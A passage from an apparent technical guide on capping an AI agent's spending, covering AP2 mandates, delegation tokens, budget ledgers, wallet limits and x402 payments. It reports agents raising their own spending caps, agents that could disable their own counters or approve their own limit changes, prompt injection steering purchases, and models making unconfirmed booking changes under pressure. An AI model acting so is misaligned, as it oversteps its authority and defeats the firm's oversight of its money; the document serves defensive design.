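The simplest workable version uses one open payment mandate for the month and leaves the daily count to the firm's own code. For January 2027 it could look like this, with the key and the hash replaced by descriptions:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range",
     "currency": "USD", "min": 0, "max": 1500},
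    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
      {"id": "s1", "name": "Harbor Data"},
      {"id": "s2", "name": "Freight Index"},
      {"id": "s3", "name": "Tidewater Records"},
      {"id": "s4", "name": "Crop Monitor"},
      {"id": "s5", "name": "Tariff Tables"}]},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payment_instruments", "allowed": [
      {"id": "data-card", "type": "card"}]},
    {"type": "payment.execution_date",
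     "not_before": "2027-01-01T00:00:00Z",
     "not_after": "2027-01-31T23:59:59Z"},
    {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
     "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 75},
    {"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "USD", "max": 300.00},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate"}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the agent's public key"},
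  "exp": 1801439999
}
```

The last line gives the expiry time, the end of January, in seconds since the start of 1970. The maximum of 75 uses is the number that $300 would buy at $4 each.

The companion checkout mandate names the same five merchants and nothing else. AP2 has a constraint for the items in a purchase, but it requires the identifier of every acceptable product and the exact quantity. The constraint's evaluation rule also doesn't support spreading one open mandate over several purchases. The firm could use this constraint for a single order planned in advance, but not for a month of purchases it can't foresee.

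Say the agent has spent $287 in 40 purchases by January 20 and then makes four requests, one after another. All four use the right card and fall within the permitted dates and number of uses.

| Request | Price limit | Seller | Total if approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 port table from Harbor Data | Pass | Pass | $291 | Approved |
| $12 price history from Freight Index | Pass | Pass | $303 | Refused |
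| $9 shipping records from a sixth seller | Pass | Fail | $300 | Refused |
| $9 phone call with an analyst at Harbor Data | Pass | Pass | $300 | Approved |

The second request is $3 over budget. The shipping records would fit the budget exactly, but their seller isn't on the list, so the agent can't buy them, however good they are. The phone call passes every test even though it isn't data, and it uses up the last $9, so the agent can't buy anything else for the remaining 11 days of January.

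### Cents or dollars

The mandate above gives the price limit as 1500 and the budget as 300.00 because the specification is inconsistent about units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its short example gives 100.50, which isn't a whole number and would be about a dollar if read as cents. The decimal is probably a mistake, because a complete mandate on the same page uses cents, with a maximum of 20000 for a payment of $199. The specification defines the budget only as a "number", without a unit, and its example is 1000.00.

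A developer who works from the wrong example could misread a limit by a factor of 100. If a verifier read the firm's 1500 cents as dollars, the agent could make a $300 purchase without the approval it should have needed, although the monthly budget would still hold. Misreading the budget itself would be more serious. If the firm wrote it as 30000 cents and the verifier read dollars, the agent would have $30,000 to spend. Writing 300.00 is safer, because a verifier that read it as cents would set a budget of $3, and the first purchase of a $4 table would fail.

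The firm shouldn't rely on this alone. Before giving the agent the mandate, it can ask the credential provider to evaluate a $4 purchase, one for $15.01 and one that would bring the total to $300.01. The provider's software should approve only the $4 purchase.

### Verifiable Intent and the move to the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed a similar format with Google. *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a version 0.1 draft, describes three signed layers. In the first, which lasts about a year, the credential provider links the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. The user signs the second layer with that key. This layer sets the limits, names the agent's key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the third layer, which covers one purchase and expires after about five minutes.

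Under these rules, the firm couldn't cover all 31 days of January with one signature. That is a small nuisance, but a fixed maximum ends forgotten permissions automatically. AP2 only recommends keeping an open mandate as short as the task allows.

Mastercard also separates the fields that verifiers enforce (amount, payee and merchant) from those that only describe the purchase (the product's name, brand, colour and size). A person who approves a mandate for "port traffic, daily, 2026" could easily assume, wrongly, that a program will check those words.

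Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords, describes the two formats as complementary. In this account, AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes the evidence of it. In practice the formats overlap, since both define limits on payees, amounts and budgets. Kaushik also warns that, without coordination, protocols will represent these limits differently, which is plausible given the confusion over cents and dollars within a single specification.

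The FIDO Alliance is now responsible for developing both. It announced this on April 28, 2026, according to PYMNTS. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the transfer will keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and further develop the two contributions. A separate group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will work on how users delegate actions to agents.

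Google released version 0.2 in the same month, and researchers were still testing it in September. A later version may well change the constraints. The type name at the top of each mandate ends in a version number, and verifiers must match the name exactly. After an incompatible change, a verifier would therefore reject an old mandate instead of misinterpreting it.

### Passing on a smaller authority

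AP2 doesn't cover an agent that hands part of its authority to another agent. Suppose the forecasting agent assigns a second agent to find port data, with a $20 spending limit. With an ordinary access token, the forecasting agent would have to pass on all its own rights or ask the issuer for a new token.

Macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, allow the holder to add conditions without contacting the issuer. They rely on a keyed hash, written HMAC(key, text), which nobody can compute without the key or work backwards to find it. The issuer has a secret key k and signs the original token by computing

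s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier).

To add a limit, the forecasting agent uses that signature as the next key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "spend at most $20").

The first agent passes on the identifier, the condition and s₁, but not s₀. The second agent can add another condition in the same way, such as restricting the token to Harbor Data, but it can't remove the $20 limit without s₀. The issuer, who knows k, recomputes the chain and checks each condition.

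Only someone who knows k can check a macaroon, and anyone who knows k can also create new tokens, so the issuer can't safely let five data sellers check them. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a seller can verify a token without being able to make one. Its conditions are written in Datalog, a small logic language that can express rules such as "this seller, before Friday". The Agent Identity Protocol, a 2026 proposal for agents that call tools and other agents, uses Biscuit tokens when authority passes through several agents and a simpler signed token when there is only one.

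None of these formats has AP2's built-in handling of money, so a budget condition is only text until someone writes code to evaluate it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) add in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that, with general-purpose tokens, each system must decide who may accept a token and whether it can be used twice.

Narrowing each token doesn't by itself keep total spending within a budget. If the forecasting agent can spend $300 and gives three other agents a token for $200 each, every token is narrower than the forecasting agent's own authority, but together they allow $600. Either the shares have to add up to no more than $300, or the verifier has to count all spending against the original token.

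### What the limits guarantee if an attacker takes over

AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". They rely on the constraints to limit the damage and describe the worst-case financial and logical effects as "strictly bounded".

The financial half of that claim is plausible for the January mandate. Whatever a web page persuades the agent to do, the agent can't use the mandate to spend more than $300, and it can only pay five known companies, up to $15 at a time. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement, so they are a much better guarantee than a low rate of successful attacks in a test.

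This depends on someone having written the constraints. Louck and colleagues examined the two sample shopping agents in version 0.2. The one for purchases with a person present creates mandates with no constraints, and AP2's own code finds no violations when the list is empty. A verifier that rejects any limit it can't interpret will therefore still accept a mandate with no limits. A developer who adapts that sample for unattended purchases would have to add them.

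The guarantee also requires every verifier to do its checks, some party to track the total correctly, and the mandate to be the agent's only way to pay. If the card number is in a file the agent can read, an attacker can get the agent to pay with it on an ordinary website that doesn't require a mandate.

The logical half of the claim is weaker. AP2 can ensure the agent buys from an approved seller, but without a list of items, it can't ensure the agent buys the right thing. Aviv and colleagues conclude that a purchase can have valid signatures and still not reflect the user's intent if someone manipulated the information the agent saw beforehand. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 and had to build their own test system, so their work shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be in real commerce.

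### Purpose, quality and accumulating commitments

The phone call with the analyst passed because the mandate lists approved sellers but not approved purposes. The firm could define a new constraint that requires the product category to be "dataset", but the seller chooses the category, so the check would only be as reliable as the seller's label. Even a correct label wouldn't show that the firm needed the dataset. The firm can ask the agent to record a reason for each purchase, which may help someone reviewing the purchases later, but a model can produce a convincing reason for almost any purchase.

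A purpose can also lapse while the mandate is still valid. If the firm drops its port forecasts on January 10, the agent may still buy port data for three more weeks. An individual proposal to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, similarly criticizes Verifiable Intent because its constraints can establish what the user authorized but don't connect the agent's action to the state of the world when it acts. A program could check a simple fact of this kind, such as whether a project is still marked as active, but the firm would have to decide beforehand which facts matter.

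Quality is also difficult to check because the verifiers approve the payment before the agent has the file. Once the file arrives, the firm's software can check that it has enough rows, covers the right dates and has few gaps. Those tests are worth writing, especially for sellers that give refunds, but a file of invented figures could pass them.

Commitments are the most expensive of these problems because they can build up through purchases that are each within the limits. Suppose the agent takes out a one-year subscription at $12 a month with each of the five sellers. Each first payment is under $15 and the five come to $60, so every check passes. The firm now owes $720 over the year. If the firm stops signing mandates in February, the payments stop, but the contracts may still be in force and the sellers can demand the money.

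Purchases can also conflict with each other. An agent might buy data under a licence that forbids the firm to combine it with data from the seller's competitor, then buy data from that competitor. A verifier that checks only the second purchase would not detect the conflict. It would also need the terms of the first licence and information about how the agent plans to use both datasets.

The firm can still have a machine check part of this. A person reads each seller's standard terms once, rejects any with automatic renewal or restrictions on combining data, and stores the hashes of the remaining texts. The code that guards the agent's key then refuses to sign unless the offer includes one of those hashes. Sellers don't need to support a new constraint, but they must include the terms in the signed offer. If a seller changes the terms at all, the code blocks the purchase until someone has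 read the new version.

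## Keeping the total under the limit

The firm's signature on the January mandate proves that it allowed $300 of spending, but the signature is still valid after the agent has spent $299. Someone therefore has to keep a running total of the agent's spending to enforce AP2's budget constraint.

### Two purchases at the same moment

Suppose that on January 20 the agent has spent $220, and the firm has suspended the $15 price limit so the agent can buy larger files. At almost the same moment, one part of the agent requests a $60 shipping file and another requests a $60 crop file. The check on the shipping file reads the total, finds $80 left and approves the purchase. The check on the crop file reads the total before the system records the shipping payment, so it also finds $80 left and approves. Both payments go through, and the total reaches $340.

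The ledger can look correct afterwards. If each check adds $60 to the $220 it read and writes back the result, the ledger shows $280, which counts only one of the $60 purchases. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a similar case in which two disconnected systems each spend the last unit of a budget and later reconcile to a balance of zero.

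If n requests, each for the same price a, are all approved using the same reading of the amount spent, total spending can reach the cap plus (n − 1)a. A price limit reduces the overshoot but doesn't prevent it. With $285 spent and the $15 price limit back in force, ten simultaneous requests could take the total to $435.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from public reports on 21 software projects. Khan also reproduced the race between sub-agents that share a budget. An unprotected counter overshot the budget in all 30 runs, while a counter with a proper lock, which makes each request wait for the previous one, never did. Because Khan searched for failures, the cases show that overruns recur but not how common they are.

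### Reserving money before paying it

The remedy is to set the money aside before the payment goes out, as a hotel does when it places a hold on a guest's card. The ledger keeps two sums, one for money spent and one for money reserved, and each purchase goes through five steps:

1. **Check.** Software outside the agent tests whether spent + reserved + new ≤ cap, where "new" is the most the purchase could cost.
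2. **Reserve.** If the purchase fits, the software adds that amount to the reserved sum. No other request may come between the check and this step.
3. **Pay.** The payment service sends the money and refuses any charge above the reserved amount.
4. **Settle or release.** After a successful payment, the actual price moves from reserved to spent and any difference becomes available again. After a confirmed failure, the whole reservation does.
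5. **Expire.** A reservation that the agent never used lapses after a few minutes. If a payment may have gone out, the reservation stays until someone establishes what happened.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $220 | $0 | $80 available |
| Request for the $60 shipping file | $220 | $60 | Fits: 220 + 0 + 60 = 280 |
| Request for the $60 crop file | $220 | $60 | Refused: 220 + 60 + 60 = 340 |
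| Shipping file settles at $55 after a discount | $275 | $0 | $25 available |

Only the reserve step can increase the sum of spent and reserved, and it runs only if the check succeeds. Settling moves at most the reserved amount from reserved to spent. The sum therefore never exceeds the cap, whatever order the requests arrive in.

A database can check and reserve in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE budget
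SET reserved = reserved + :new
WHERE id = 'data-2027-01'
  AND :new > 0
  AND spent + reserved + :new <= cap;
```

If the statement changes no row, the purchase would exceed the limit and the software refuses it. When two requests arrive together, the database makes one wait and then checks it against the updated figures.

Wang's Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (*AESP*, 2026) builds the same rule into the program that signs an agent's cryptocurrency payments. The program checks the budget and reserves the amount as one step. The reservation becomes a debit as soon as the agent receives the signed payment, because the agent could submit it at any time after that. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system from their company, ChainIT. It reserves money before issuing a single-use credential for one exact transaction. If the system works as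 described, every usable credential has money reserved for it.

The reservation for a fixed-price dataset equals its price. A call to a language model has no fixed price, so the software must reserve a safe estimate. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more exact method came close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. If the firm reserves $5 for each call that costs $1, then $100 covers only 20 calls at a time, although they will cost $20 in total.

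An estimate can also be too low, because some models produce hidden reasoning that the provider bills for but the caller's output limit doesn't restrict. Zhu and Wang's guarantee holds only if every purchase has an enforceable maximum charge. That condition is hard to meet for compute because cloud bills are delayed.

### Lost replies and repeated requests

Suppose the software sends the payment for the shipping file but gets no reply. After 30 seconds it treats the payment as failed and releases the $60. The agent buys the crop file, and then the shipping payment completes. The total is $340 again, even though the software reserved the money correctly both times.

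As Zhu and Wang explain, a payment that never happened looks exactly like one whose confirmation is late, so a longer timeout wouldn't solve the problem. Before releasing the money, the software needs evidence that the payment hasn't happened and can't happen later. The payment service can provide this by confirming that it has no record of the payment and blocking any delayed copy of the request.

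Without that evidence, the safe choice is to treat the money as spent. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, follows this rule for the resources it counts. It releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started, and charges the full reserved amount if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. The forecasting firm could therefore lose the use of $60 for the rest of the month because of a payment that never went through, although it can have a person investigate and release the money by hand.

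The agent also shouldn't simply try again. Blackburn and colleagues treat a timeout after a possible payment as an "unknown state" and require the system to look up the original payment before sending another. The usual tool for this is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries of one purchase. A payment service that has already received the key returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The ledger should also match the key to the existing reservation and reuse it. Otherwise, a retry of the shipping payment would need another $60 and fail.

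Ordinary code should create the key, because a model that starts over after an error may treat the retry as a new purchase and create a different key. The payment service should also reject a reused key if the amount or seller has changed. The key only prevents the agent from paying for the same purchase twice. The shipping file and the crop file are different purchases with different keys, so only the reservation keeps their total within the budget.

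Zhu and Wang proved that a system of this kind stays within its budget through crashes, lost replies and repeated messages. They also tested a version with two database processes, which they crashed on purpose. Their checks caught a timeout refund they had planted. The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to pay and that the ledger doesn't lose its records. The firm would have to ensure both itself.

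### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

The forecasting agent may hand some of its purchases to sub-agents. Whatever it allows them to spend has to come out of its own budget. If it gives two sub-agents copies of its permission to spend the remaining $80, they can overspend in the same way as the three agents with $200 tokens. It can prevent this by giving each of them $40 and keeping nothing.

Tokens under the Agent Identity Protocol carry a budget that can only shrink as agents pass authority along. In an example from *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a coordinating agent with $5.00 gives a research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper $0.10. But each figure is a ceiling for one token, and the verifier only checks that it isn't negative. The verifier doesn't add up earlier purchases, so the helper could keep spending with its $0.10 token until the token expired. Prakash leaves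 tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. The protocol blocked all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but none involved repeated spending with a valid token.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that does move the money. When an agent hands $40 to a sub-agent, the library subtracts $40 from the agent's own budget. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $80 could hand over −$50 and be left with $80 − (−$50) = $130. Version 0.0.4 fixed this by requiring every amount to be finite and non-negative. It also fixed a bug that let an agent keep running after its dollar budget was gone.

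The reservation check has the same weak point. A request for −$50 always fits under the cap and lowers the reserved sum, so the database statement above requires a positive amount. A real refund also reduces the total, but the ledger should accept refunds only from the payment service. Concordat's dollar budget also depends on the application reporting each cost correctly, because the library has no model prices built in.

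In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) has each sub-agent inherit its parent's spending total, so a sub-agent that starts when the total is $220 can spend no more than the remaining $80. The paper's proof follows a single chain of agents and does not cover two sub-agents of the same parent. Both could start from $220 and spend $80 each, unless the system keeps one total for them and handles their requests one at a time. Muruaga does require requests to be handled one at a time when sub-agents run at once, but for a different check, which blocks forbidden combinations of actions.

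Wang's AESP handles this case by reserving each sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget and recording each of the sub-agent's payments against the parent. The sub-agents together can't spend more than the top agent's limit, however many there are. A person must also sign the policy for every new sub-agent, which may be too slow for an agent that starts dozens a day.

As with the five parallel mandates, splitting the budget can leave money idle. If two sub-agents have $40 each, neither can buy a $60 file. A shared ledger avoids this, but every sub-agent has to reach it before each purchase. Zhu and Wang show that no design can fully avoid the trade-off. If two sub-agents that are allowed to spend the same dollar lose contact, either one of them has to stop spending or they may both spend it.

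A shared ledger is simpler for the forecasting firm, whose sub-agents probably run in one place. A fixed share makes more sense for a sub-agent that another company operates. The firm should take back an unused share only after the sub-agent can no longer spend it. It also has to check for copies when it combines shares, because adding two permissions that trace back to the same $40 would authorize another $40 of spending.

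### Where the limit can sit

Even with a correct total, how reliably a firm can stop an agent from overspending depends on where it puts the limit. The simplest place is the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. A prompt might tell the agent never to spend more than $300 a month, but nothing stops the payment if the model ignores that instruction.

Sikaroudi tested a similar instruction, which required an airline's service agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. With cooperative simulated customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed it in all 50 tasks. When customers told the agent to stop asking and just do it, Haiku made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did so in 13 of 50 tasks. Concordat prevented this by withholding the tools for changing bookings until the customer's message contained a yes.

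The test didn't involve budgets, but an agent that is short of money for a task faces similar pressure. The violations were also easy to miss. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with unconfirmed changes, because the final booking was correct.

A limit in the agent's own code doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In Khan's tests with a single agent, a four-line Python counter kept spending within the budget in all 30 runs, and a much larger library did no better. A counter protects well against honest mistakes, but whoever controls the agent's computer can switch it off. That may include the agent itself if it can edit files.

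With a wallet policy service, another company holds the wallet's secret key and enforces the spending limit. Fireblocks, which stores digital assets for businesses, checks each payment against the customer's rules before signing it for the agent. The rules can cap each payment and the total per hour or day, restrict recipients, and require a person's approval above a threshold. Fireblocks warns that its payment agent enforces no spending limit of its own, so if the customer sets no rules, the only limit is the wallet's balance.

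Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, requires customers who set their own limits on an agent's wallet to cap spending per transaction, per day, per week and per month. The forecasting firm could choose $15, $75, $150 and $300, which includes the $75 daily limit it couldn't set directly with AP2's constraints. If a customer sets no limits, the default is 100 USDC a month. Whichever service the firm uses, the documentation may not specify how payments in progress count toward the limit. The firm can find out by leaving $80 in the budget and sending two $60 requests at once.

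A card or account balance is a cruder limit, but it needs no rules. If the firm puts $300 in a separate account without credit, the agent can't normally spend $400 from it. Fireblocks recommends keeping an agent's balance small and refilling it on a schedule, so that a badly written rule can't expose much money. If the account refills automatically whenever it runs low, the balance no longer limits total spending. A single balance also can't cap data and compute separately, so the firm needs an account for each. A balance doesn't limit what the firm owes on bills that arrive later, and the broker has to check the exposure on trades that can lose more than they cost.

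With some stablecoin payments, the agent signs first and the money moves only when the seller's intermediary submits the payment. An agent with $80 could sign two $60 payments before either one settles. Only one can succeed, so the agent can't spend more than its balance, but the other seller may already have delivered the data.

Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can enforce a limit without a company in the middle. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to do this. A contract can give the agent a role that permits only certain actions, but a role alone doesn't limit the total. A token allowance lets the agent's address take up to a fixed total from the owner's balance. The token's contract subtracts each payment from the allowance, but it doesn't reset the allowance each month or restrict who receives the money. A smart-contract wallet under the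 ERC-4337 standard can do both, because the owner can program it to check past spending and other conditions before each payment.

The blockchain puts all transactions in one order, so if the shipping payment comes first and leaves $20, the crop payment fails. But a bug in the code can let an attacker take the money, and blockchain payments can't be reversed.

Allowances can also let spending exceed a wallet service's limits. Circle counts an allowance in full when the agent approves it, but doesn't check the recipient's later withdrawals. Under a monthly cap of $300, if the agent approves $100 in January and the recipient waits until February to draw it, $400 could leave the wallet in February. The firm should approve only the amount each purchase needs.

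| Where the limit sits | Who could break it | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model by mistake, or anyone whose text it reads | Nothing about whether the agent obeys |
| Agent code | Anyone who controls the agent's computer | Nothing without access to that computer |
| Wallet policy service | The service, or whoever manages the firm's rules | Payments on a public blockchain, but not the rules |
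| Card or account balance | Anyone who can add money or extend credit | The balance and payments, from the bank or blockchain |
| Smart contract | Whoever can replace its code or use the owner's key, or finds a bug | The rule, the total and each payment |

These limits work better together. The firm could give the data wallet a $300 balance and also set the four caps, so that if one safeguard fails, the other still applies. But separate limits don't hold total spending to the amount of any one of them. An agent with a $300 cap on its card and another on its wallet can spend $600. AESP has this problem even within one wallet, because it counts each digital asset separately. A cap of 300 on each of two dollar stablecoins permits $600 of spending.

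### What attestation and proof add

Remote attestation can help someone outside the firm, such as a client whose money the agent spends, check that the software contains a limit. A processor with this feature computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The client can compare the hash with that of a published program to confirm that this exact program holds the ledger. The client has to trust the processor's manufacturer, but not the firm's description of its system.

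Attestation shows the client that the firm is running the published program, but not that the program is correct. If the program reads the total before it locks the ledger, it still has the $340 bug. A formal proof can rule out that bug by showing, in steps a computer can check, that no sequence of requests takes the total above the cap.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines attestation and proof in a program called the Airlock, which carries out an action by the agent inside it only if the agent submits a valid proof with it. In the paper's example, a travel agent has a budget of €2,000 that covers commitments as well as completed payments. To book a hotel for €900, it has to prove that the total, including fees, will stay within the budget. The agent can freely choose the amounts and order of its bookings. Even if someone manipulates it, it can't exceed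 the budget, because it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

A proof covers only what its description of the world includes. If the description omits a 3% card fee, the agent can prove that $300 of purchases fits the budget, but the firm will pay $309. The guarantee also doesn't cover a second payment card outside the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues list the tool descriptions among the things users still have to trust.

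The forecasting firm doesn't need a proof for each purchase to enforce a simple monthly cap, since the check is a single addition. It would gain more from proving the ledger code once. Proofs for individual actions are more useful when the rule is too complicated for a fixed check, or when a client and a contractor don't trust each other's software.

### Who can change the limit

None of this helps if the agent can change the cap. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found in 2026 that agents raised their own spending caps. An agent can do this without a hostile motive, because raising the cap is an obvious way to finish a task when the money runs out.

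The firm needs to protect more than the cap itself. An agent that can reset the running total to zero gets another $300, as does one that can create a second wallet with its own budget. Starting a new session may have the same effect. Muruaga acknowledges that Bounded Agents can't catch an attack spread over several sessions, because each session begins with an empty history. A per-session budget would have the same gap, so the firm should set a monthly budget for the account instead.

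Wang keeps the rules, totals and reservations in storage that the agent can't write to, and the signing program accepts a new policy only with the owner's signature. The program also reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself. If it relied on the agent's description, the agent could get a $300 payment signed by describing it as $15. Wang states that all of this depends on the agent having no other route to the signing key.

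AESP requires stronger confirmation from the owner for riskier changes. Raising a budget or removing the whole list of approved recipients takes a fingerprint or face scan, while adding one recipient takes an ordinary confirmation. Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to its rules. Circle confirms changes with a one-time code sent by email, so an agent that can read that inbox could approve its own request. The forecasting firm should have the codes sent to an email account the agent can't reach, and check that the agent can't reset the account's password.

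People can still approve a bad change if the agent asks often enough. Wang gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes and notes that AESP doesn't limit how many an agent can send. The firm could consider increases only at its monthly budget review. It can let anyone, including the agent, lower the cap at any time, because a lower cap can delay the work but can't increase what the firm might lose.

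## Buying data and paying by the request

The forecasting agent's data purchases range from a $4 port table to a single freight price for a few cents. Sellers would lose money on the smallest purchases if the agent paid by card. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard US rate for online cards as 2.9% plus $0.30. The fee would be about 42 cents on the $4 table and about 30 cents on a five-cent price, six times the price itself. Sellers often avoid this by offering subscriptions, but the firm doesn't let its agent sign up for those. Newer protocols let software pay for each request instead.

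### How an x402 payment works

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, has numbered status codes, such as 404 for a missing page. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the web's engineers set aside code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997 for online payments that never caught on. Coinbase and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, revived the code for x402, which launched in May 2025.

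Suppose the agent wants today's price for shipping a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam, and Freight Index charges five cents. That would be a typical price: the *x402 price index* gives a median of five cents for the services it checked on August 19, 2026. Coinbase's *How it works* and Cloudflare's *x402* describe the messages:

1. The agent requests the freight price from the seller's server.
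2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and lists the amount, the token it accepts, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server asks the facilitator to verify the signed payment.
5. The server does the work, in this case looking up the price.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain.
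7. The server sends the freight price and a confirmation of payment.

According to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, the signature covers one transfer of a specific amount and leaves no lasting approval. The firm has to reserve the five cents between steps 2 and 3, before the agent signs. The signature also expires, so if the connection drops at step 6, the firm's ledger can release the reserved money after the expiry time, provided the payment isn't on the blockchain.

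The seller does the work before it collects payment, so it loses a little effort if the buyer's wallet is empty. The buyer pays before it receives anything, and if the seller takes the five cents and returns an invented price, the facilitator can't refund the buyer because it never holds the money.

### Fixed prices and "up to" prices

The steps above use x402's "exact" scheme, in which the agent signs for the full price. That doesn't suit a seller who learns the cost only after finishing the work, such as a company that charges for a language model's answers by length. Under the "upto" scheme, the agent signs for a maximum amount and the seller charges for actual use. In an example from the documentation of Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, the buyer authorizes $0.10 and the seller charges $0.04.

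The maximum is enforceable, but the seller measures the use. Polygon's *Per-inference billing* suggests charging for text generated, computing time or size of output, and a buyer has no way to check the computing time. A dishonest seller could charge the full ten cents every time. The firm should therefore compare "upto" sellers by their maximum prices until it has a record of what each one charges.

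The firm also can't always release the unused six cents straight away. According to thirdweb's *Server Side*, sellers who use thirdweb's payment software can charge one signed payment several times, up to its maximum, until it expires. The ledger therefore has to keep the whole ten cents reserved until the payment expires.

Few sellers offered the scheme in mid-2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found it on 259 of about 25,000 services in Coinbase's catalogue. One address accounted for 185 of those and had never settled a payment on Base.

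### The Machine Payments Protocol and single-use cards

Stripe and Tempo, which runs a blockchain for payments, published the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)* describes an exchange almost identical to x402's: the server answers with a payment challenge, the client retries with a payment credential, and the server returns the resource with a receipt. MPP gives the buyer more ways to pay than x402 does, and its *Frequently asked questions* lists stablecoins, cards and Lightning, a network for small bitcoin payments.

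For frequent small purchases, the agent can open an MPP session. A session on Tempo needs only two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to settle, however many payments the agent makes in between (CryptoSlate, *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*). Coinbase has a similar scheme for x402, in which the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request.

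A single-use card is a card number that an issuer creates for one purchase, usually with its own spending limit. A thief who copies the number afterwards can't use it. Most data companies already take cards, and a buyer who receives nothing can dispute the charge with the issuer. But the seller still pays ordinary card fees. At 2.9% plus $0.30 per purchase, these are at most 5% of the price only when the price is at least $14.29, which is close to the firm's $15 limit for one dataset.

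| Method | Cost of paying | Smallest practical payment | Getting money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | A fraction of a cent in network fees, which the facilitator usually pays | Less than a cent | Only if the seller sends it back |
| MPP session with stablecoins | Two network fees per session, plus any processor's charge | Less than a cent, if the session totals at least one cent | Only if the seller refunds it |
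| Single-use card | About 2.9% plus $0.30, from the seller | $0.50, or about $15 to keep fees under 5% | Seller's refund or a dispute through the issuer |

The minimums for MPP sessions and cards come from Stripe's *Machine payments*, and other processors may set different ones. The low cost of x402 may not last. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) estimates that network fees on Base came to about a fifth of a typical payment in August, when facilitators were absorbing them. Circle reduces these fees by settling many payments in one batch.

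The firm should use x402 or an MPP session to buy freight prices at five cents each. A single-use card makes more sense for a $15 file from a seller the firm hasn't used before, because the right to dispute the charge is worth more than the fee.

### AgentCore payments: a maximum and an expiry

AWS sells a service that handles these exchanges for the agent. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced in August that the service had left preview and now supported MPP and "upto" payments as well as fixed-price x402. The Paypers reports that the customer can fund the wallet by card or with the stablecoin USDC, and that the agent never handles the wallet credentials directly.

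The agent pays within a session. As AWS's *Create a payment session* explains, the developer gives each session an expiry time and, optionally, a maximum spend. AWS refuses any payment request that comes after the expiry time or would exceed the maximum. If the firm opens a 30-minute session with a $5 maximum, the agent can buy 100 freight prices at five cents each. AWS refuses the 101st, and it refuses every request after half an hour even if the agent has spent only $1.

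Each new session has its own maximum, so the firm still needs its monthly budget. AWS's command-line tool can open a new session automatically, and an AWS package lets a coding agent set up both the wallet connection and the session. This saves developers time, but the firm's own software should open the sessions so that the agent can't give itself more money. That software should also reserve each session's maximum from the $300 until the session ends.

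The firm's limit of five data purchases a day suits $4 tables, but at five cents a request it would stop the agent after it had spent 25 cents. Sessions fix this because the firm can count a session with one seller as one purchase, provided that its own code also checks who the seller is. That check is needed because the session's two limits cover only money and time.

### How much people use x402

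*The x402 Foundation Has 17 Premier Members and 75 Million Transactions* (Vaughn, July 2026) reports 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million over the previous 30 days. CryptoSlate, using data from the analysis company Artemis, reports 2.89 million for May after adjusting for artificial traffic. The first figure is 26 times the second, but that ratio greatly overstates the adjustment's effect.

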